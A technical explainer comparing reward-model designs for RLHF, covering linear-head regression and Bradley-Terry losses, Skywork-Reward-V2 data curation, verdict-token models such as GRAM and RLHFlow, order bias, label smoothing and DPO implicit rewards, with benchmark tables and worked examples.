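Annotators can rate each reply separately instead of comparing two. A linear head can learn from these ratings by regression, which trains the network to minimize the squared difference between its score and the rating. Comparisons between the two approaches used to be unreliable because each had its own dataset. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and replies.

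Annotators rated each reply on a five-point scale and then judged whether one reply in each pair was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team dropped pairs with large disagreements or no clear winner, which left 6,766 for training. Annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the preferences contain information that the ratings do not.

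To use the strength of a preference, the team gave each pair a magnitude m of 1, 2 or 3 and compared three losses, where σ is the logistic function and c and r are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies:

- regular: −log σ(c − r)
- margin: −log σ(c − r − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(c − r)

Suppose the chosen reply is much better, so m is 3, and the scores differ by 1. The regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the difference is well above 3, although the 3 is only a code for "much better". The scaled loss is equivalent to training on the pair three times with the regular loss. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model described in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), also weights pairs by magnitude, using magnitudes from GPT-4o.

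All the models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and learned from annotations of the same replies.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Written verdict only | 90.0 |
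| Written justification, then verdict | 88.1 |

Regression and the scaled loss perform about equally well, and using both in sequence is slightly better than using either alone. Extrapolating the weight changes from the second stage raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard in October 2024. The choice between ratings and preferences evidently matters little for performance if the loss uses all the information in the labels, but it does affect what the scores mean. The regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 and have no fixed meaning.

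The last two rows are relevant to the choice between a linear head and written verdicts. With the same backbone and replies, both linear-head approaches beat models that wrote their verdicts as text, and training those models to imitate human justifications made their verdicts worse. The dataset was small and the human explanations were free-form, and Wang and colleagues warn that other data could lead to a different conclusion.

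Their best model scored 5.7 points below an older reward model from the company Skywork AI on RewardBench's hard chat section, but the gap depended heavily on who had labelled the data. It was at most 2.2 points on the subsets with human labels and 10.8 to 19.2 points on those with GPT-4 labels. The Skywork model was trained partly on GPT-4's judgements, so it may simply have learned GPT-4's preferences.

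### How Skywork-Reward-V2 selected its data

By 2025, new open reward models were bringing little improvement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. The team suspected that the preference data was the cause, so they kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the preference pairs.

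They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these contain prompts or replies written by language models, and over 95% are in English. Many of the labels were wrong or arbitrary, and checking them all by hand was not feasible.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want from a reply, and how to judge the pair. Fewer than 20 annotators then checked some of the pairs. They had to look up factual claims and have code run, and they could consult language models, but they made the final choice themselves. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, they would have checked roughly 100,000.

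In each round, the team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. When the model ranked a pair wrongly, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When it ranked a pair correctly, they retrieved fewer pairs the more confident it was, such as four at a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. This focused the labelling on the reward model's weaknesses and used the human judgements to guide many more labels than people could produce.

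The second stage processed the remaining pairs, about 39 million, without further human labelling. The team used two reward models as filters, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" one trained only on human-checked pairs. If the best model disagreed with a pair's label, language models judged the pair again. To stay in the dataset, a label had to agree with the gold model and with either the best model or the language models. About 26 million pairs remained. People who reviewed samples agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one.

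### Results on seven benchmarks

The team trained models on Qwen3 backbones with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and on Llama backbones with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They also released an experimental Llama 8B version, whose training data includes some of the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

The table gives scores in percent and includes four benchmarks not yet described. PPE Preference consists of votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website. PPE Correctness has questions with checkable answers. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task. JudgeBench has difficult pairs of responses in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

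| Model | Reward-Bench | Reward-Bench 2 | RM-Bench | Judge-Bench | RMB | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
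| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| V2, Llama 8B, experimental | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 88.6 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher mean score than INF-ORM, which is about 40 times its size, although INF-ORM still scores higher on both versions of RewardBench. The improvement is especially large on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The older Llama 8B model scored 49.3% on these and the new one 86.5%, so a model with a linear head can evidently learn to prefer the correct answer even when the wrong one is more elaborate.

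Most of the benchmarks use labels from language models or automatic checks, so the team also compared the models' judgements with people's on an internal test. The Llama 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The advantage over much larger models therefore shrinks or disappears at the smallest sizes.

### What made the data useful

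Adding more data did little by itself to improve the models. A model trained on an early version of the dataset plus 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than the model trained on the starting set. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore INF-ORM. Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on nearly 40 existing public datasets, one at a time. The best mean score was 69.4, and combining all the datasets gave 68.9. The model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored 63.6, and the one trained on its successor, HelpSteer3, scored 68.2.

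Much of the improvement depended on human-checked examples. After eight rounds, the curated data gave a mean of 79.0, or 83.0 with the reversed pairs, compared with 72.2 for the original data. When language models and a reward model curated the data without any human-checked examples, the mean was 74.2.

Human annotators helped mostly by checking carefully. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the mean from 71.0 to 71.4. With the notes on each pair, they raised it to 72.1, and with search engines, language models and the full checking procedure, to 74.2. This makes sense because language models classed about three-quarters of the pairs as objective, and finding a factual mistake depends more on research than on taste. For the same reason, the success of the curation is weaker evidence about preferences where reasonable people differ.

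### The comparison with generative reward models

Liu and colleagues state that their models outperform generative reward models, which write their verdicts, often after an analysis. On RM-Bench, the standard Llama 8B model scores 92.8, compared with 83.9 for RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning reward model, and 82.7 for J1, a 70-billion-parameter model. Because these comparisons are between whole systems with different training data, they show that a model with a linear head can score higher, but not that the linear head is the better readout.

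On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, averaged 86.2, higher than both Llama 8B reward models. It scored 89.8 in reasoning and 100 in coding, compared with 75.5 and 78.6 for the standard Llama 8B version. The standard version scored higher in knowledge, 76.6 to 67.5, and slightly higher in mathematics.

The team also combined the judgements of all the language models that had helped to label the data. This ensemble averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, level with the standard Llama 8B model and below the experimental one. A single pass through an 8-billion-parameter model can therefore match an ensemble of much larger models on average. The ensemble was clearly better than both the standard and experimental models on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, where problems have checkable answers, but the experimental model was ahead on the other five benchmarks.

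The Llama 8B model remained competitive in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that it averaged 85.6 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 83.8 for a system that uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to judge by written criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork linear-head model had the highest average on three general benchmarks, 90.3 compared with 87.2 for the paper's own criteria-based method. But the criteria-based method did better on precise instruction-following, scoring 81.9 compared with 64.1 for the Skywork model.

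### Is the head or the data the limit?

Comparing the two generations of Skywork models nearly isolates the effect of the data. The older model in the table used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and about 80,000 pairs. With the same backbone and the same kind of head, the 26 million curated pairs raised the mean by 16.7 points. Gemma 2 9B scored 66.9 on RM-Bench when *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained it on the older pairs, while Liu and colleagues report 86.1 with their new data. The training recipes differ in some details, but gains this large are hard to explain without the data, so the linear head was not what kept the earlier models near 70.

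The backbone also affects the score. When trained on the same curated data, the 8B Qwen3 model scores 8.4 points higher than the 0.6B Qwen3 model, and the Llama 8B model scores another 6.5 points higher. Nobody has explained the gap between the two 8B models, which could reflect differences in pretraining or in how well the training settings suited each family.

Even with better data, the linear head may limit performance on some tasks. Precise instruction-following is a plausible candidate, since checking whether a reply has exactly five sentences or avoids a certain letter takes several steps, and a linear-head model must finish them all in one pass through the network. Even the experimental model scored only 67.8 on this part of RewardBench 2, compared with 97.3 on safety. But the data could also be responsible, because pairs decided by such details may be rare in public collections. Training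 a model with a different readout on the same 26 million pairs would separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

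## Taking the reward from the probability of a verdict word

A verdict-token reward model uses the probability of a word such as "A" or "Yes" as its judgement. It keeps the language model's output layer, so training starts from a model that already links its hidden states to such words. In the comparisons below, these models mostly beat linear heads on reasoning problems and unfamiliar data. However, most compare two answers at a time, so the order of the answers can affect the verdict, and ranking a long list takes more computation.

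### Training on one letter

To turn a preference pair into a training example, software writes out the conversation, adds the two replies under the labels A and B, and usually includes an instruction to name the better one. The correct next token is the letter of the chosen reply. If the chosen dinner reply, with rice-flour pasta, is A and the rejected one, with garlic bread, is B, the loss is −log P(A), where P(A) is the probability that the output layer gives to "A". Language models learn from ordinary text with the same loss, but here it applies to a single token.

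The software also randomises which reply comes first. If the chosen reply were always in position A, the model could bring the loss close to zero by answering "A" every time.

The output layer spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, so the model also has to learn that only two letters are acceptable. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.72, "B" 0.18 and all other tokens together 0.10. If "A" is correct, the loss is −log 0.72, or 0.33. Of this, 0.22 comes from the choice between the letters, since "A" has 80% of their combined probability and −log 0.80 is 0.22. The other 0.11 is −log 0.90 and comes from the probability on other tokens. This part soon shrinks, because the target in every example is one of the same two letters.

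In another variant, the prompt contains a single reply and asks whether it is good, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". This works well when the training data consists of people's answers to the same yes-or-no question. Preference pairs fit less well because developers have to label the chosen reply "Yes" and the rejected reply "No", so a decent reply that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible reply.

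### From Sparrow to RLHFlow

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, an experimental dialogue agent, including a ban on financial advice (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They asked people to lure Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then to judge whether it had. The team fine-tuned Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter decoder-only model, to predict these judgements. The prompt contained the dialogue and one rule, and the target was a verdict word, "Yes" or "No".

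Because the rule was part of the prompt, one model could check all 23 rules. Glaese and colleagues chose this format because it performed well with little data. To save memory, they froze the lowest 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers so that the rule model could share them with the policy. Sparrow used the verdict word only for yes-or-no questions. For overall preferences, they trained a separate model that gave each response a score, much like a linear-head reward model.

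A year later, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to preference pairs in *SLiC-HF*, using 64,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one model to label a single summary "Good" or "Bad" and another to pick the better of two by answering "A" or "B". Both started from the 11-billion-parameter T5, which has an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, so neither was decoder-only.

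The "A" or "B" model agreed with people on 73.23% of held-out pairs, and the "Good" or "Bad" model on 71.34%. The two models had the same backbone and type of readout, so the difference of almost two points must come from their inputs and how the labels were made. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the fact that the "A" or "B" model, like the annotators, compared two summaries. Information lost in the "Good" and "Bad" labels could also contribute.

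The team then trained summarisation models on the judgements of each reward model and asked people to compare their summaries with those of an earlier OpenAI model trained with PPO. People preferred the new summaries in 66% of comparisons when the "A" or "B" reward model was used and in 56% when the "Good" or "Bad" one was used. Only the 66% result was statistically significant.

The open-source project RLHFlow adapted the two-answer format for a decoder-only model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (*RLHF Workflow*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to continue a prompt with "A" or "B". They divided the probability of "A" by the combined probability of both letters to get the probability that the first response is better. They also trained a linear-head model on the same backbone, so the two designs can be compared fairly directly.

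### The verdict is still a linear readout

The output layer stores one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Write h for the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and u_A and u_B for the rows that belong to "A" and "B". The score for "A" is h · u_A. To turn scores into probabilities, the layer exponentiates each one and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both letters, so it cancels when only their relative probability matters:

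P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = exp(h · u_A) / (exp(h · u_A) + exp(h · u_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h · (u_A − u_B))).

The result is the logistic function of h · (u_A − u_B), so the verdict-token model also has a linear readout. In Llama 3 8B, each row has 4,096 numbers, so u_A − u_B has 4,096 weights, as many as a linear head would have.

The first real difference is where the weights come from. A linear head starts with random weights, which Kumar and colleagues showed distort the backbone early in fine-tuning. The rows for "A" and "B" come from pretraining, and an instruction-tuned model can already use them to answer multiple-choice questions. When Dong and colleagues only prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to act as a judge, it averaged 70.7% over the four RewardBench categories, whereas a random head would start at about 50%.

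The two kinds of model also differ in what the hidden state contains. A linear-head model computes a separate hidden state for each reply, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends on w · (h_c − h_r), where h_c and h_r are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected replies. The model compares the replies only through this subtraction. A verdict-token model computes a single hidden state after both replies, so every layer can compare them. For example, if two programs differ in one line, attention can match the corresponding lines and pick out the difference.

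These differences usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. The one-answer variant offers a way to separate them. A model could score a single reply as h · (u_Yes − u_No) and train on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It would then differ from a linear-head model only in its starting weights and in the question at the end of the prompt.

### Order bias

When the model reads both replies together, tokens in the second reply can attend to the first, but not the other way round. Swapping the replies therefore changes the hidden states and can change which reply the model prefers, or how strongly. A linear head that scores each reply separately cannot have this problem.

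Suppose the rice-flour reply is in position A and the model gives it a probability of 0.69. With the replies swapped, the same reply is in position B and gets 0.55. The average, 0.62, is a better estimate than either figure because each reply has been in each position once.

In log-odds, a probability of 0.69 is log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, and 0.55 is 0.20. These values fit a preference of 0.50 for the rice-flour reply, plus 0.30 when it comes first and minus 0.30 when it comes second. Log-odds of 0.50 correspond to a probability of 0.62, which is the average of 0.69 and 0.55, so averaging has removed the effect of position.

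In this example the model picks the rice-flour reply in both orders. If its preference for that reply were only 0.10 and the effect of position stayed at 0.30, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.45. The model would then pick whichever reply came first, and a test that used only one order would record this as a firm choice.

Randomising the order of the replies during training removes the incentive to favour one position, but individual verdicts can still change when the replies switch places. Wang and colleagues therefore average over both orders when they use GRAM, their verdict-token model. This doubles the number of passes through the network.

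### RLHFlow's two Llama 3 models

The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on RewardBench, in percent.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting only | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Linear head | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Verdict token | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The two trained models are within two points of each other in every category except reasoning, where the verdict-token model leads by 8.3 points. One would expect a side-by-side comparison to help there, for example in spotting a bug.

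An advantage in one category could also come from different training data, but Dong and colleagues list the same mixture for both models. It contains about 850,000 pairs from ten public datasets, including about 162,000 from UltraInteract, which contrasts correct and incorrect reasoning. According to that list, the linear-head model had just as many reasoning examples.

The model card for the linear-head model, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* (2024), gives the backbone and the training script but not the preference dataset. It reports 88.3% on reasoning, compared with 86.4% in the paper, which would narrow the gap to 6.4 points. The released model may come from a slightly different run, or the benchmark procedure may have changed.

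The linear head used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 512, while the verdict-token model used 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 128. Different designs often need different settings, so the comparison may still be fair, but the paper does not report a search for the best settings for each. The experiment is good evidence that the verdict-token recipe as a whole was better at reasoning, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the pretrained weights, the joint reading or the training settings.

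### GRAM's unsupervised stage

Wang and colleagues designed GRAM to learn from unlabeled answers, because preference labels are expensive and a language model can generate unlimited pairs of answers to the same prompt. GRAM's training therefore has two stages, and only the second uses preference labels.

In the first stage, the model learns to write both answers, one after the other, given the prompt. With x for the prompt and a and b for the answers, the loss is

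−log P(a | x) − log P(b | x, a).

The first term is ordinary instruction tuning. The second trains the model to predict one answer given the other, which the team expects to teach it how answers to the same prompt relate. Neither term depends on which answer is better, so swapping the answers creates more examples.

The second stage trains the model on "A" or "B", as described above. The team applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, which Yang and colleagues also used. They ignored the labels in the first stage, so its "unlabelled" answers came from a preference dataset.

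Removing the first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. Keeping it but training only on the first answer lowered the score by 1.9 points, which suggests that predicting the second answer helps. More unlabelled data generally improved results, with the largest gain coming from the first 200,000 examples.

However, a version with only the first stage, which uses no preference labels, performed comparably on RewardBench once a prompt suffix forced it to answer with a letter. Some of that ability must come from the instruction-tuned backbone, as RLHFlow's prompting result also suggests.

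### Label smoothing and the Bradley-Terry loss

GRAM's second stage also uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct letter to slightly below 100%. If the smoothing factor ε is 0.1, the target is 90% for the correct letter and 10% for the other.

Write d for the difference h · (u_A − u_B), and σ for the logistic function. When "A" is correct, the smoothed loss over the two letters is

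−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

For the logistic function, log σ(−d) equals log σ(d) − d. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

−log σ(d) + ε d.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with d in place of the difference between two scores. The second is a penalty that grows with d and disappears without smoothing (ε = 0). Training a verdict-token model this way therefore minimises a regularised Bradley-Terry loss.

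When ε is 0.1, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41. At a gap of 2.2 the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, and at 5 it is 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51. The loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, where the probability of the correct letter is exactly 0.9. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum, so training can keep widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This encourages overconfidence and is especially harmful when the label is wrong.

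The derivation doesn't depend on where d comes from, so developers could add the same penalty to a linear-head model. Yang and colleagues did something similar in their experiments with softened labels. Label smoothing therefore makes the two designs more similar and gives no reason to prefer either.

Smoothing raised the 3-billion-parameter GRAM's RewardBench score from 82.1 to 83.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ε = 0.1 gave the best RewardBench score, while ε = 0.01 did better on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs (71.9% compared with 70.4%). The team chose 0.1 after seeing these test results, so GRAM's RewardBench score is probably slightly inflated.

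### GRAM on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The next table compares models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same preference data. The Unified-Feedback test pairs come from the same source as the training data, while RewardBench and HHH-Alignment contain pairs from other sources. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
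| Linear head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Linear head with text-generation loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Verdict token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Verdict token with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain verdict-token model scores 2.5 points lower than the plain linear head on familiar pairs, but 5.9 and 4.3 points higher on the others. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the verdict-token model also scores higher than the linear head on RewardBench (78.8 against 72.8), and GRAM scores 83.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verdict-token task discourages overfitting because it is harder, as the model has to handle two answers and an instruction in one sequence. They did not test this explanation separately.

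A second explanation is that the linear head was poorly trained. Both baselines used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. That is twice the rate Dong and colleagues chose for their verdict-token model and five times the rate they chose for their linear head. If a randomly initialized head needs a lower learning rate, using the same rate for both models puts it at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss, which protects the hidden states, recovers 3.3 of the 5.9 points on RewardBench. Much of the gap may therefore come from damage to the hidden states during fine-tuning, which better training can reduce.

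The size of the gap should also not obscure the effect of data. Dong and colleagues' linear head averages 84.7 over the four RewardBench categories, close to GRAM's 85.1, with a different preference mixture and the older Llama 3 8B. (Wang and colleagues also list RLHFlow's verdict-token model in their results, but with 76.8 on hard chat instead of the 65.8 that Dong and colleagues reported. That row seems to belong to another model.)

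GRAM also did well at picking the best of many answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated up to 244 answers to each prompt, the reward model being tested selected one, and an independent reward model trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm scored it. With the baseline reward models, these scores began to fall beyond about 54 answers. Larger sets contain more answers that a reward model overrates, and it tends to select those. GRAM largely avoided the decline. The independent reward model was itself a linear-head model, so the experiment measures agreement with another network and only indirectly with people.

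### Adapting GRAM and training a policy with it

The first stage was most useful when labels were scarce. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for summaries with only 5,000 labelled pairs. The table shows how accuracy depended on the unlabelled answers used in the first stage.

| Unlabelled answers in the first stage | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4 |
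| 100,000 general pairs including summaries | 71.6 |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Even answers to unrelated prompts raised accuracy by almost 11 points, so the model must learn something general about answers in the first stage. Pairs of summaries added another 7.3 points. For a developer with a specialised task, this suggests generating many answers to prompts from that task before paying for labels.

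The GRAM model with both stages reached 75.6% on summaries after further training on 3,000 labelled pairs, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs. GRAM also did better than the baselines on harmlessness when there were few labels.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B policies with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare them with a baseline system. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

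| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (before PPO) | 3.1 |
| Linear head with text-generation loss | 4.1 |
| Verdict token | 5.8 |
| Verdict token with label smoothing | 7.9 |
| GRAM | 11.1 |

The models rank in the same order as they do on RewardBench, but the linear head scored each answer by itself, while the verdict-token models gave the probability that the answer was better than a reference answer from the policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that a relative reward makes training more stable. If so, part of GRAM's advantage over the linear head comes from how the team used the reward.

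Developers can often switch between the two readouts in existing software. *G-Core* (2025), which describes an RLHF training system, notes that models that score by token prediction can replace linear-head models. It adds that token-prediction models can become more accurate by writing out their reasoning before the verdict.

### Ranking more than two answers

With a linear head, software scores each answer once and sorts the answers by score. Like PairRM, a verdict-token model needs pairs, and comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison advances, so picking a single winner takes n − 1 comparisons. To get a full ranking, Wang and colleagues picked one answer at random as a reference, compared each of the others with it, and sorted them by their probability of beating it. This also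 takes n − 1 comparisons, but the ranking can depend on the choice of reference.

Suppose there are eight replies to the dinner conversation, which is 840 tokens long, and each reply is 120 tokens. The table shows the computation required if the verdict-token model is given each pair of replies in both orders. It excludes the instruction and any reduction from reusing computation.

| Method | Comparisons | Passes | Tokens processed |
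| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head | None | 8 | 7,680 |
| Verdict token, knockout or reference | 7 | 14 | 15,120 |
| Verdict token, every pair | 28 | 56 | 60,480 |

Dong and colleagues used their linear-head model when they needed to rank many responses, partly for this reason. They also wanted to penalise long responses, and subtracting a penalty from a score is easier than correcting a verdict about a pair. For tasks other than reasoning, they considered the linear head accurate enough.

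The shortcuts also assume that the verdicts are consistent. With a linear head, if a lasagne scores higher than a risotto and the risotto higher than a curry, the lasagne must score higher than the curry. A verdict-token model computes a new hidden state for each pair, so it can rank the lasagne above the risotto, the risotto above the curry, and the curry above the lasagne. Averaging over both orders doesn't prevent this.

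With such a cycle, the winner of a knockout tournament is arbitrary, because whichever dish sits out the first round wins. If the lasagne meets the risotto first, the lasagne advances and then loses to the curry. If the risotto meets the curry first, the risotto advances and then loses to the lasagne.

A cycle can accurately reflect the labellers' majority preferences, however. Suppose one labeller ranks the dishes lasagne, risotto, curry, a second ranks them risotto, curry, lasagne, and a third ranks them curry, lasagne, risotto. Two of the three prefer lasagne to risotto, two prefer risotto to curry, and two prefer curry to lasagne. A verdict-token model could predict all three majorities correctly, but a model that gives each dish a single score can't. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry model gives all three dishes the same score.

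Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model may miss some of the complexity of human preferences but regard it as a useful approximation. A verdict-token model, unlike Bradley-Terry, can produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Whether this helps depends on how many of the cycles reflect real disagreement and how many are errors. Pairwise accuracy cannot distinguish the two because it treats every pair separately. Testing this would require human judgements of all three pairs among the same three answers, from enough people to tell a stable majority from noise.

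## Linear heads and implicit rewards compared on the same decoder

RLHFlow and GRAM changed both the readout and the input, because their verdict-token models read two answers at once. An implicit reward model allows a cleaner comparison with a linear head. Both score one answer at a time, but the implicit reward model computes its score from the language model's probabilities for the answer's own words. Researchers can train both on the same backbone with the same pairs and loss, so only the readout differs. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, the linear head was usually more accurate on familiar data and reworded answers, while the implicit reward was more accurate on code and on one of two sets of mathematics problems.

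### The implicit reward

Implicit rewards come from Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the policy before training. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the reward, the policy that does best under this objective is

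P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The reference model's probability for each answer goes up or down according to the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice because there are far too many answers. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining term, β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)), is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly.

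Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the rice-flour reply from −120 to −110 and lowers that of the garlic bread reply from −100 to −105. The implicit rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, which gives a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.82 for the rice-flour reply. The garlic bread reply is still about 150 times as probable as the rice-flour reply, but the implicit reward measures only the change in log-probability.

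Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. If implicit reward models turn out less accurate, the likely reason is therefore the solution that training reaches, not a limit on the preferences the formula can represent. Scoring takes more compute than with a linear head because both the trained model and the reference model have to process the answer.

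### Judging answers without being able to write them

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why implicit reward models often do worse on unseen pairs. They began with the popular explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder job. Raising the reward of a correct answer means raising its probability, so the model seemingly has to learn to write correct answers, while a linear head only needs to recognise them.

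The team proved that this argument fails. Their counterexample is a new model made by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities so that they total 1. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the new model ranks all pairs correctly. But the total probability of the correct answers has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model solved a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new model would solve it at most about once in 45 million, despite ranking every pair correctly.

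To test this, the team used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The team trained Pythia-1B, a small decoder-only model, on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was a valid cycle and the rejected answer was not. On 200 unseen networks, the linear head was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit reward 99.3%. But when the team had the implicit reward model write one route for each network in the training and test sets, none of the routes was correct.

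### How one training step changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues' explanation concerns how training on one pair affects answers outside that pair. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that training changes only the linear head or the output layer and leaves hidden states fixed.

Take the linear head first. Write h_c and h_r for the hidden states at the end of the chosen and rejected answers, and h for the hidden state at the end of some other answer. One small training step changes the other answer's reward by

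η g h · (h_c − h_r),

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong ranking. The reward rises if h is more closely aligned with h_c than with h_r. The words of the answer matter only through the hidden states.

Suppose a user asks whether rice-flour pasta would work in a lasagne. The chosen answer, "Yes", has a hidden state of (0.9, 0.1), and the rejected answer, "No", has (−0.8, 0.2), so the difference is (1.7, −0.1). If pretraining has put "Certainly" at (0.8, 0.3), its dot product with the difference is 1.33, and its reward rises even though the word was not in the training pair. For "Never", at (−0.7, 0.3), the dot product is −1.22, and its reward falls.

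The implicit reward works differently, because a language model computes the probability of a one-word answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it processes the answer. That hidden state is the same for all four words, so their probabilities differ only because each word has its own row of weights in the output layer.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.2, "Certainly" 0.2 and "Never" 0.1. A training step that teaches it to prefer "Yes" raises the output score of "Yes" by 0.1, lowers that of "No" by 0.1 and leaves the other two scores alone. Because "Yes" gains more probability than "No" loses and the total must stay at 1, "Certainly" falls from 0.200 to 0.194 and "Never" from 0.100 to 0.097. Both log-probabilities drop by 0.033, so the implicit reward for "Certainly" falls and the difference between it and the reward for "Never" doesn't change.

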